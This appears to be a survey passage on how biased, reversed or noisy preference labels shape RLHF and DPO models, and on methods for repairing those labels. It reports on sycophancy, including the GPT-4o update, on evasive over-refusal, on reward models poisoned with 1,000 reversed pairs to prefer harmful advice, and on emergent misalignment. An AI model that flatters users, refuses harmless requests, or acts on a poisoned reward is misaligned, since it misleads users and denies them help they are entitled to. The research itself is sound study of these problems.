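Removing a length preference can make a model worse in ways that don't show up when only length is measured. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

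Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to the penalty redirecting training toward another feature that the reward model rewarded. The cause could be simpler, since a short answer has less room for caveats. Asking the original model for equally short answers and measuring their confidence would help separate the two explanations. In either case, a developer who checked only length would have considered the correction a success.

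Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. The trained model writes answers that are not in the test set, and its behaviour depends on reward differences that the test did not measure. Developers therefore have to examine new answers from the trained model and track features besides the one they corrected. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers surveyed reported enough evidence to establish success by this standard. The proof also covers DPO, although the experiment with confidence used reinforcement learning.

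### Labels that favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, to predict the raters' choices from these features.

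The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

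A six-point preference for agreeable answers is still enough to matter. It turns even odds into 56 to 44, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the optimal DPO model would raise those odds to the tenth power, making an agreeable answer about 11 times as probable as an otherwise equal one. DPO amplifies the preference for truthful answers in the same way, so whether the model agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them depends on which preference is stronger.

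In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues paired corrections of 266 misconceptions with persuasive, sycophantic answers that endorsed the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

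These crowd workers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so an answer that agreed with those beliefs didn't flatter them. Well-written falsehoods probably persuaded them, and access to a reliable source might have fixed many of their labels. In HH-RLHF, the rater was also the user in the conversation and could have enjoyed being agreed with, which better information may not correct.

Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Earlier training must therefore have contributed, so the labels aren't the only cause.

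Recent work suggests that the bias depends on the labellers and interacts with other biases. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset of human comparisons, raters prefer optimistic answers that leave out criticism, while Reddit users prefer answers that stress harms and negative consequences. Lamparth and colleagues found that length and sycophancy were linked in the answers of eight language models, so correcting for one could change the other.

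### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update with reinforcement learning, not DPO. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, it explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each of which rates a single reply instead of comparing two. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. It didn't publish an experiment that isolated the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

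The incident is still relevant to preference pairs because the users' feedback seems to have been consistently biased in one direction. OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a related reason. Users in a pre-release trial appeared to like the new model, but a trial that measures what users like can share the bias of a reward based on the same thing. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it launched the update based on the other results.

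### Finding features that nobody thought to check

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 features in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues instead extract the features from the dataset. They published the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* in October 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The method first converts each completion into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one completion's embedding from the other's, which largely cancels what the two have in common. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from a dictionary of 32 entries, using only about four for each pair. This limit tends to make each entry represent a recurring difference between completions, such as one using bullet points and the other not. The sign of the entry's value shows which completion has more of the feature.

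A language model names each entry after reading five pairs with large values. Another model applies the name to 300 pairs it hasn't seen, and the researchers drop any name that doesn't significantly predict the entry's values. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the labels:

$$P(\text{first completion preferred})=\sigma\big(\alpha_0+c_j z_j+\gamma\,\Delta\ell\big).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $c_j$ is its effect, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant. The formula includes the length difference $\Delta\ell$ so that the effect of length isn't attributed to features that are more common in longer answers.

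Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit votes from SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results concern taste and conduct more than accuracy. The table lists some of the features and the average change in an answer's predicted win rate when it has each one.

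| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 |
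| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and omits criticism | 10% | +12 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement over guidance | 18% | +10 |

The refusal result is the most important for alignment. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content. LMArena's users overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe answer. HH-RLHF's raters tended to prefer the refusal, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory labels.

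To test whether these votes did damage, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values on the refusal feature. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B with and without the swaps. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, the swaps raised accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper's advertised 37% safety gain is this difference in percentage points. Accuracy on other kinds of questions didn't change significantly.

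The reward model originally did far worse than guessing, which shows how consistent the bias was. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues didn't train a chat model on the relabelled pairs, so the size of the effect on refusals is unknown. The same votes also affect public rankings. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's scores with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

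The features capture only part of what drives raters' choices. On average, they recovered 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing. The figure was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the list must omit much of what mattered to the HH-RLHF raters. The features are also only correlated with raters' choices and may not have caused them. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature from the labels even if raters didn't care about it.

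### Whether the feature is a real preference

People may, however, want these features. A long answer can contain more useful information, and a list can be easier to follow. One Community Alignment rater said a list helped them read and understand the route of a bike tour. Correcting for such features could make a model less useful while appearing to remove a bias.

The most direct way to test whether a feature such as length affects preferences is to change it and keep everything else the same. *One Bias After Another* does this for reward models with school mathematics questions, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. It tests whether verbosity makes a model prefer an incorrect answer, which nobody asking a mathematics question would want, but doesn't require the model to be indifferent to length. Researchers could test human raters with the same kind of pairs.

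When raters lack information, developers can supply it and see whether the choice changes. If a rater picks a sycophantic answer about a misconception but switches after reading a reliable source, they didn't want to be misled. A rater probably does like lists if they still prefer a bulleted version after learning that both versions have the same content.

It also helps to look at prompts where the feature should matter. Community Alignment's raters seem to dislike sustainability as a topic, though 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the raters disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the questions, so the labels reflected a real preference for staying on topic. A model trained on these labels could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it. New pairs with prompts about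 the environment would show whether it had, and could correct the problem.

The Community Alignment dataset records who made each choice, and raters varied most in whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. Learning each person's preference from up to 16 conversations slightly improved predictions of their later choices, which suggests a stable taste rather than carelessness. A single model would impose the majority's taste on that 18%, so letting users choose the format makes more sense than correcting the labels.

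None of these tests would necessarily overturn the LMArena votes. A user who asks for something harmful and votes against the refusal may know what the answer contains and want it anyway. The vote then accurately reflects that user's preference, and swapping the label replaces the user's standard with the developer's. The swap may well be justified because the harm can fall on other people, but the preference data can't provide that justification.

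## When the labelled definition of alignment is itself wrong

Replacing users' votes with the developer's standard helps only if that standard is sound. If it is wrong, careful raters still apply it consistently, a second round of labelling agrees with the first, and the loss falls as usual while the model learns the wrong behaviour. In the most extreme case, the standard is exactly reversed, so raters mark the worse response in each pair as the preferred one.

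### A reward with the wrong sign

One such reversal happened by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Raters saw four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it. A reward model $r$ learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised

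$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and the second term penalises drifting away from it.

A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward $R$, which includes a penalty for moving away from natural language. This would usually be easy to spot, because the penalty becomes a bonus and the model produces gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, which apparently cancelled the first flip for that term. Training then maximised $-r(x,y)$, the negative of the reward learned from raters, with the penalty working normally, so the model wrote fluent text of the kind raters liked least. It quickly learned to produce only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to stop training,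 similar to the Andon cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories stop the production line.

The labels in this episode were correct. The error was in the reward for reinforcement learning, and DPO played no part. A developer using DPO could get the same reversal by mixing up two column names, though. Swapping every chosen and rejected completion turns each Bradley–Terry score $r$ into $-r$, so the ideal model becomes

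$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reference model appears in this formula as before and keeps the text fluent, so developers can't rely on gibberish as a sign that the labelled definition is wrong.

The raters' instructions also shaped what the reversed model wrote. Because raters had to give explicit text the lowest scores, the reversal ranked it highest. Without that rule, the lowest-scoring continuations might have been merely sad.

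### A thousand pairs with the harmful answer chosen

Puri and Prakash deliberately reversed labels to find out how far the damage spreads. They used questions about eight areas in which people seek advice: careers, finance, home repairs, law, medicine, relationships, sport and computer security. Each training set held 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance, while the 799 test pairs came from all eight areas. Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, so a trained model couldn't do well on the test just by recognising the style of the training pairs.

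The prompts contain no belief or plan for the answer to endorse, which rules out sycophancy as an explanation. The harmful answer recommends something dangerous in about half the pairs and talks the user out of something they need in the rest. In one medical pair, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly identify a febrile seizure, but the harmful one says a trip to the emergency department is usually unnecessary, while the sound one says a doctor should see the child that day.

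Puri and Prakash started with two public reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, both already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned both models with rank-32 adapters for one pass through the 1,000 pairs, which took 63 updates. As a control, they trained the same models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. The results for the Llama reward model were as follows.

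| Training pairs | Harmful answer scores higher, all areas | Same, excluding the training area | Average score gap, harmful minus sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −37.1 |
| Politeness control (medical) | 9.5% | 7.7% | −3.0 |
| Reversed medical | 87.6% | 86.0% | +2.6 |
| Reversed financial | 97.6% | 97.3% | +3.6 |

(The paper also gives 95.5% for the financial model in several places, but its figures for the eight areas average 97.6%.) The Qwen reward model behaved similarly, at 91.5% after medical training and 95.7% after financial training. The effect was weaker in some areas. For example, the Llama model trained on medical pairs preferred harmful relationship advice only 55% of the time.

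The change lowered scores only slightly on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers to questions about facts, mathematics, safety and other topics. The original Llama reward model scored 83.8 overall, and the reversed versions scored 79.0 and 78.5. Both still beat the unmodified Qwen reward model, which scored 77.9. A developer who chose a reward model by this score could therefore pick one that prefers harmful advice and reject one that doesn't.

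On the same benchmark's safety questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 89.8% after financial training and to 85.3% after medical training, so the reversed models still picked the safe answer most of the time. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. The training pairs all contain bad advice that sounds competent, and many safety questions don't resemble them.

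They also tested the reward models on pairs written for eight open-ended questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. The Llama reward model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training, up from 0.5%. These rates were 69% and 90% on the question about a husband, but only 0% and 3% on the question about historical figures. The reversal seems to carry over best to questions that resemble requests for advice.

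### What changes inside the reward model

A reward model scores an answer by taking the dot product of the hidden state at the answer's last token with a fixed direction. A smaller angle between the two therefore means a higher score, and an angle above 90° means a negative one. Before fine-tuning, the average hidden state in the Llama model was at 77.9° to the scoring direction for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones.

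Training on politeness reduced the difference to 1.2°, with sound answers still closer to the scoring direction. Training on harmful answers reduced it by a similar amount and then slightly reversed it, so that harmful answers were closer by 1.0° to 1.4°. The scoring direction hardly moved.

These two changes happened in order. After 10 of the 63 updates, the original difference had shrunk by about 70%, but the Llama reward model still scored the sound answer higher in more than 90% of pairs. Narrow training of any kind seems to bring the scores of the two sorts of answer close together, after which a small further change can reverse their order. This could explain why 1,000 pairs can undo so much earlier training. But Puri and Prakash haven't shown that the first change is necessary for the second. A useful test would be to reverse the labels while forcing the model to keep its original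 score gaps.

None of the control's labels favoured harm, yet it shrank the average score gap from 37 to 3 and led the model to prefer the harmful answer in almost a tenth of the pairs. With full fine-tuning, that share rose to 19.4%. Puri and Prakash suggest that the politer answers resembled the harmful ones in being more reassuring and less specific. The politer answers also contained more hedges than the answers they were paired with, as did the harmful answers in the test set.

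### Preferring harmful text without writing it

Training on the same 1,000 pairs shifted the language models less towards harmful answers than it did the reward models. As an earlier section reported, DPO on the financial pairs moved Llama much further than Qwen towards giving the harmful answer the higher average log-probability per token, and the medical pairs produced the same pattern. Llama favoured the harmful answer in 24.8% of medical test pairs before training, 54.2% after SFT and 66.8% after DPO. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 22.5%, 46.3% and 30.0%.

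The results differed again when Puri and Prakash had the models write answers to the eight open-ended questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, about as often as in the original study with insecure code. DPO produced none in 800 answers, and the average alignment score was 98.2. If those answers are independent, a true rate much above 0.4% is unlikely.

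So DPO changed which of two texts was more likely under Llama without visibly changing the model's behaviour. One reason is that the comparison covers only two fixed texts, and the model might never write either. A typical test answer is about 175 tokens long, so any particular wording has a tiny probability. If the sound text has a probability of $10^{-80}$ and the harmful one $10^{-79}$, the harmful text is ten times as likely, but the model will almost certainly write something else. DPO can also produce this ratio by making the sound text less likely, whereas SFT has to raise the probability of the harmful text itself.

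DPO's gradient may also have mostly faded after a very small change to the model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, which Puri and Prakash used, a margin of 2 requires the log-probability gap between the two answers to move by 20. Over a 200-token answer, that is 0.1 per token, enough to change a token's relative probability by about 10%. A shift of that size could reverse which of two texts is more likely, if they started with similar probabilities, while leaving the answers the model generates mostly unchanged. SFT has no reference model, and its gradient doesn't fade just because the harmful text becomes more likely relative to the sound one.

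This might also explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. If Qwen usually favoured the sound answer by more than 0.1 per token before training, the same shift would leave most of its rankings unchanged. The two models started with similar shares of harmful preferences, but those shares don't show how large the gaps between answers were. Differences in how fast the two models learn could also produce this result. Most of these figures come from single runs.

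The two tests also use different questions. The likelihood test uses requests for advice, while the writing test uses open-ended questions. Even the reversed reward models preferred the harmful answer far less often on the open-ended questions. A fairer comparison would have the DPO models write answers to the advice questions and check those for harm. Until someone does that, the 800 answers are weak evidence of how a DPO model trained on reversed labels would answer the retirement question.

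Reversed preferences could still affect what a model writes if a developer uses the reversed reward model for reinforcement learning. Puri and Prakash didn't test this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a related experiment where a prompted model graded answers and rewarded incorrect ones. Reasoning models trained against that grader became increasingly misaligned, and the effect was considerably stronger in models without safety training. The paper's hypothesis is that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it trains on its own answers than when it imitates fixed ones. If a model almost never gives bad advice, there is little for a reversed reward to reinforce. Puri and Prakash cite work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which a short period of SFT overcame this obstacle in open models.

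DPO can change what a model writes, despite the zero in 800. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods for restoring safety to models that had lost it. DPO, with the safer answers marked as chosen, restored it best in most cases, but the models did somewhat worse on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper measured safety as the share of unsafe questions that got an unsafe answer, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero.

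### When harmless comes to mean refusing

The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a real preference dataset, contains a version of that mistake. The chosen reply is the one that raters didn't mark as more harmful, so they didn't have to judge whether it was good. When a user asks for something dangerous, "I don't know" will beat almost any reply that engages with the request, because it contains nothing harmful.

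*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. Once it had met an objectionable request, it could also give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to raters rewarding evasive responses to harmful inputs. The raters applied their rule correctly, since an evasive reply is the less harmful of the two. But the rule had them judge whether a reply contained anything harmful instead of whether it handled a harmful request well.

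The way Anthropic collected the conversations may have made this worse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, explains that raters' choices made conversations more beneficial in the helpfulness part but more harmful in the harmlessness part, where raters chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic wanted raters to be able to trick the model fully, but came to believe that this difference made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. A conversation that keeps getting more harmful contains few examples of an assistant declining one request and then helping with the next, which might be why the model got stuck.

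*Constitutional AI* replaced the rule with one that still has the assistant refuse to help with unethical requests, but requires it to always engage and explain its objections. A pair might contain a vague, evasive reply and a refusal that discusses the request and gives reasons. If a rater thinks the discussion carries even a slight risk, the evasive reply is chosen under the old rule but rejected under the new one.

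A rule that equates harmlessness with refusal also affects harmless questions. Suppose a log-linear model describes each prompt by two features, whether it is harmful and whether it sounds dangerous. Let the reward for refusing rather than helping be

$$a\cdot\text{harmful}+b\cdot\text{sounds dangerous}.$$

If every prompt in the data is harmful and also sounds dangerous, the labels determine only the sum $a+b$ of the reward's weights on those two features. Training from zero raises both weights equally, so when the margin reaches 4, each is 2. A question about how to kill a frozen program sounds dangerous but isn't harmful, so the learned reward favours refusing it by 2. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the log-odds of refusing rise by $2/0.5=4$, which multiplies the odds by about 55. A model that used to refuse such questions 1% of the time would now refuse 36% of them.

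More prompts of the same kind would not help. The developer has to add harmless prompts that sound dangerous and label the helpful answer as chosen. The labels then require $a+b$ to be positive and $b$ to be negative, and the model can learn to refuse for the right reason. But if raters are told to pick the less harmful reply, they have no reason to choose the helpful answer to the question about the frozen program, because both replies are harmless.

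### Over-refusal in recent models

XSTest, the first benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts whose wording resembles unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Researchers calculate over-refusal from the safe prompts alone. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, measures it as the share of answers to those 250 prompts that a classifier marks as refusals. OR-Bench later extended the approach to 80,000 prompts. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the OR-Bench results for 32 models showed that safer models tended to over-refuse more.

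In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested models on newly generated harmful and harmless prompts, which the models can't have seen in training. They built the harmful prompts from documented incidents and the harmless ones from Wikipedia articles on subjects close to the safety boundary. A judge model decided whether answers to the harmful prompts were safe and whether answers to the harmless ones engaged with the question. The table shows seven of the 14 models they list.

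| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Helpful answers to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.5% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 across the 14 models. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 nevertheless scored above 92% on both kinds of prompt, so Deniz and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two kinds share too many surface features for current alignment objectives to separate them. Claude 4.5 refused about a tenth as many harmless prompts as Claude 3.5, but scored six points lower on the harmful ones. The correlation may partly come from developers choosing different compromises between the two goals. The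 procedure also favours prompts on which models disagree, so these percentages don't show how often the models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use.

Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model applies the right rule. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the target protein, which is harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous. In May 2026, 19 models refused anywhere from under 1% to almost 95% of the same prompts. The paper instead scores each model by the difference

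$$J=P(\text{refuses}\mid\text{dangerous target})-P(\text{refuses}\mid\text{harmless target}).$$

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall.

These measurements don't show how much of the over-refusal comes from preference labels. Anthropic's models refused far more often than others in the protein test, but 99.8% of their refusals had the same recorded reason and seemed to follow a few fixed templates. Weidener and colleagues attribute these refusals to the service through which people reach the models, not to the models' weights. A filter in that service can refuse a request regardless of the training labels. However, the paper also cites some evidence of a link with training data: von Recum and colleagues found that the mix of refusals in post-training datasets correlated strongly with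 how models behaved after release.

A response that sounds like a refusal can still be unsafe. In the SSP-Bench tests, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gave safe answers 85.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version. Deniz and colleagues read examples from a separate set of attacks and found that the larger model often opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. A rater who checks only the first sentence could mark such an answer as the safer one.

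The developer's own tests may contain the same confusion. One public leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues examined averages nine safety tests into a single score. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether a classifier flags its output. The ranking by this score had almost no correlation with the ranking on new harmful prompts (Kendall correlation −0.016), while the ranking by the average of the seven refusal tests had a correlation of 0.670. A developer who checks a newly trained model with a single safety score may not find out which of these definitions the model learned from the labels.

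### A rule that covers only some of the cases

A definition can also be right about every pair in the dataset and still be too narrow. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The pairs came from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to decide who is a good teacher. With no further information, the right answer is "Not answerable". If the text adds that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, the right answer is the man.

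Paraschou and colleagues turned 3,847 questions about gender into 7,694 pairs, each with the right answer as the chosen completion and a wrong answer as the rejected one. They then tested the models on all nine attributes that BBQ covers, including age, religion and disability. Overall accuracy improved for most attributes. But on questions with too little information to answer, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models, and it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

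Every label followed a sensible rule, and the labels were correct for gender. The pairs contained no examples of the rule applied to appearance or disability. The models may have learned from the questions with enough information to name a person more readily, but learned when to hold back only for gender. The average over both types of question hid the damage, because improvements on questions with enough information outweighed it. Developers who define alignment through one attribute therefore need to test the others separately, including on ambiguous questions, where stereotypes can most influence the answer.

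### One pair, two reasonable definitions

Sometimes people can't agree on which rule is wrong. Suppose a user pastes in a patient's medical record and asks the model to paraphrase it. One completion keeps the patient's name, address and diagnosis. The other is equally clear but leaves out everything that could identify the patient.

A rater who defines good conduct as protecting personal information will choose the version of the patient's record without the identifying details. Another who defines it as doing what the user asked will choose the complete version, because a doctor can't use a record that doesn't identify the patient. Both raters have read the answers carefully, and each would choose the same way again.

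SSP-Bench takes the first view. It inserts invented personal details into medical and legal documents and counts an answer as a leak if it repeats them. On average, models repeated the details 93.9% of the time when asked to paraphrase the text and 14.9% of the time when the prompt was a structured query to a database agent. For GPT-5, the rates were 93.4% and 0%. Deniz and colleagues present the paraphrasing result as a vulnerability, because the models comply when a request sounds innocent. On the second view, much of that 93.9% is correct behaviour, since the models were asked to paraphrase the text.

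If a developer picks one definition, DPO will teach the model to apply it to similar requests, including those for which the other definition would have been better. If the developer mixes the two and 70% of raters favour privacy, the labels on this pair imply a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, in favour of removing the details, which is not a compromise that suits everyone. A method that looks for randomly flipped labels may treat the other 30% as mistakes, although those raters followed a consistent rule.

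Raters keep disagreeing partly because the prompt doesn't say who is asking or who will read the result. A treating doctor needs the name, and a journal editor shouldn't have it. If the developer writes the intended reader into the prompt, most raters on both sides would probably choose the complete version for the doctor and the anonymous one for the editor. But people who know all the circumstances can still disagree about other questions, such as whether a model should help with risky biological research, and the developer then has to choose a rule that some careful raters will consider wrong.

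## Finding and repairing bad labels

Even after a developer settles on a labelling rule, some labels in the dataset will break it. Corrected losses can limit the average harm from random flips, but they don't identify which labels to fix. It is hard to tell from a label alone whether it is wrong, so finding the mistakes takes further evidence, which can come from a model's own probabilities, a reward model, similar records, a judge model or another person.

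### Perplexity

In 2024, Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, proposed PerpCorrect, which looks for labels that contradict a model's own probabilities. Perplexity (PPL) measures how improbable a model finds a text, and its logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token. For each pair, PerpCorrect calculates

$$D=\log\mathrm{PPL}(x,y_c)-\log\mathrm{PPL}(x,y_r).$$

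A positive $D$ means that the model finds the chosen completion less likely per token than the rejected one. Before preference training, $D$ doesn't separate correct pairs from flipped ones, because its values for both spread evenly around zero. Kong and colleagues therefore first train a copy of the model with DPO on about 50 cleanly labelled pairs.

Swapping the completions in a pair reverses the sign of $D$. Randomly flipped pairs should therefore form a mirror image of the correct ones, and the method fits the whole dataset with two bell curves:

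$$h(D)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal N(D;\mu,\sigma^2)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal N(D;-\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu<0.$$

The copy then trains again on the clean pairs plus the most extreme pairs from the dataset, with the labels at the high end flipped. After several rounds the curves move apart, and the method flips every remaining pair above the point where they cross. (The paper says in several places that it flips the pairs below this point, which contradicts its own definition and is presumably a slip.)

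Setting the two terms equal puts the crossing at

$$D^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{2|\mu|}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and $\sigma$ is 1. If the curves are centred at −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.69, and flipping every label above it still leaves 11% of the labels wrong. If the centres are at −2 and 2, the same method leaves only 1.7% wrong. The result depends mostly on how well the copy has learned to separate good answers from bad ones.

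PerpCorrect worked very well on Golden HH, a dataset derived from HH-RLHF. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2-7B reached a reward accuracy of 53.2% with DPO, 90.5% with rDPO and 94.9% with PerpCorrect followed by DPO. With 10% flipped, the accuracies were 92.5%, 96.7% and 97.5%. On the OpenAssistant dataset with 40% flipped, Phi-2, a smaller model, reached only 68.5% with PerpCorrect, against 52.4% with DPO, so the pairs in that dataset are probably harder to tell apart. Accuracy also rose with the number of clean pairs. On Golden HH with 40% flipped, it was 81.4% with 10 clean pairs, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200.

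Kong and colleagues injected all of these flips at random, which is the case where the mirror image applies. If raters mostly mislabel short correct answers, the wrong labels come from one part of the distribution and the two curves no longer fit. As with RW-DPO's weights, you can't tell from the fit alone which group is wrong, so you need the clean pairs to identify it. If the person who checked those pairs shares the raters' bias, the method will reproduce it.

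### Flipping labels with a reward model

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all the original labels in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They flipped every label that the model contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. To test whether this helped, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on each version of the data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the resulting models' answers with those of the SFT model.

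| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| After flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so its standard error is roughly 0.8 points. The gain on HH-RLHF is much larger than that, but the gain on TL;DR could easily be due to chance.

The procedure looks circular because the reward model learned from the labels it corrected. It flips labels that don't fit the pattern in most of the others, even if that pattern is a bias. If raters usually favour longer answers, it will tend to flip the label when a rater picks a better short one, which makes the length bias in the data more consistent.

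This problem affects the win rates less, because a separate model judged newly written answers without using the flipped labels. The win rates are decent evidence that flipping made the HH-RLHF labels more useful for training, but not that 25% of the labels were wrong. If the reward model was right about 60% of its flips, it repaired 15% of the dataset and broke another 10%, which would still be a net improvement. The flipped dataset may also help because it is more consistent and easier to learn. A useful control would delete the same 25% of pairs instead of flipping them. Training the reward model on one half of the data and using it to correct the other half would stop it from memorising the labels it has to check.

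The circularity is worse in the rest of the paper, where Xu and colleagues use the flipped labels as ground truth for every experiment. A reward model agreed with all of those labels by construction, so they are unusually easy for another reward model to match.

An outside reward model hasn't learned from the labels it checks, unless they were in its training data, as some were in Djuhera and colleagues' audit. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) flipped the UltraFeedback labels that one such model, ArmoRM, flagged as wrong in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. With those labels flipped, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. These gains are much smaller than the one on HH-RLHF, though the datasets and tests differ.

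### Comparing a label with its neighbours

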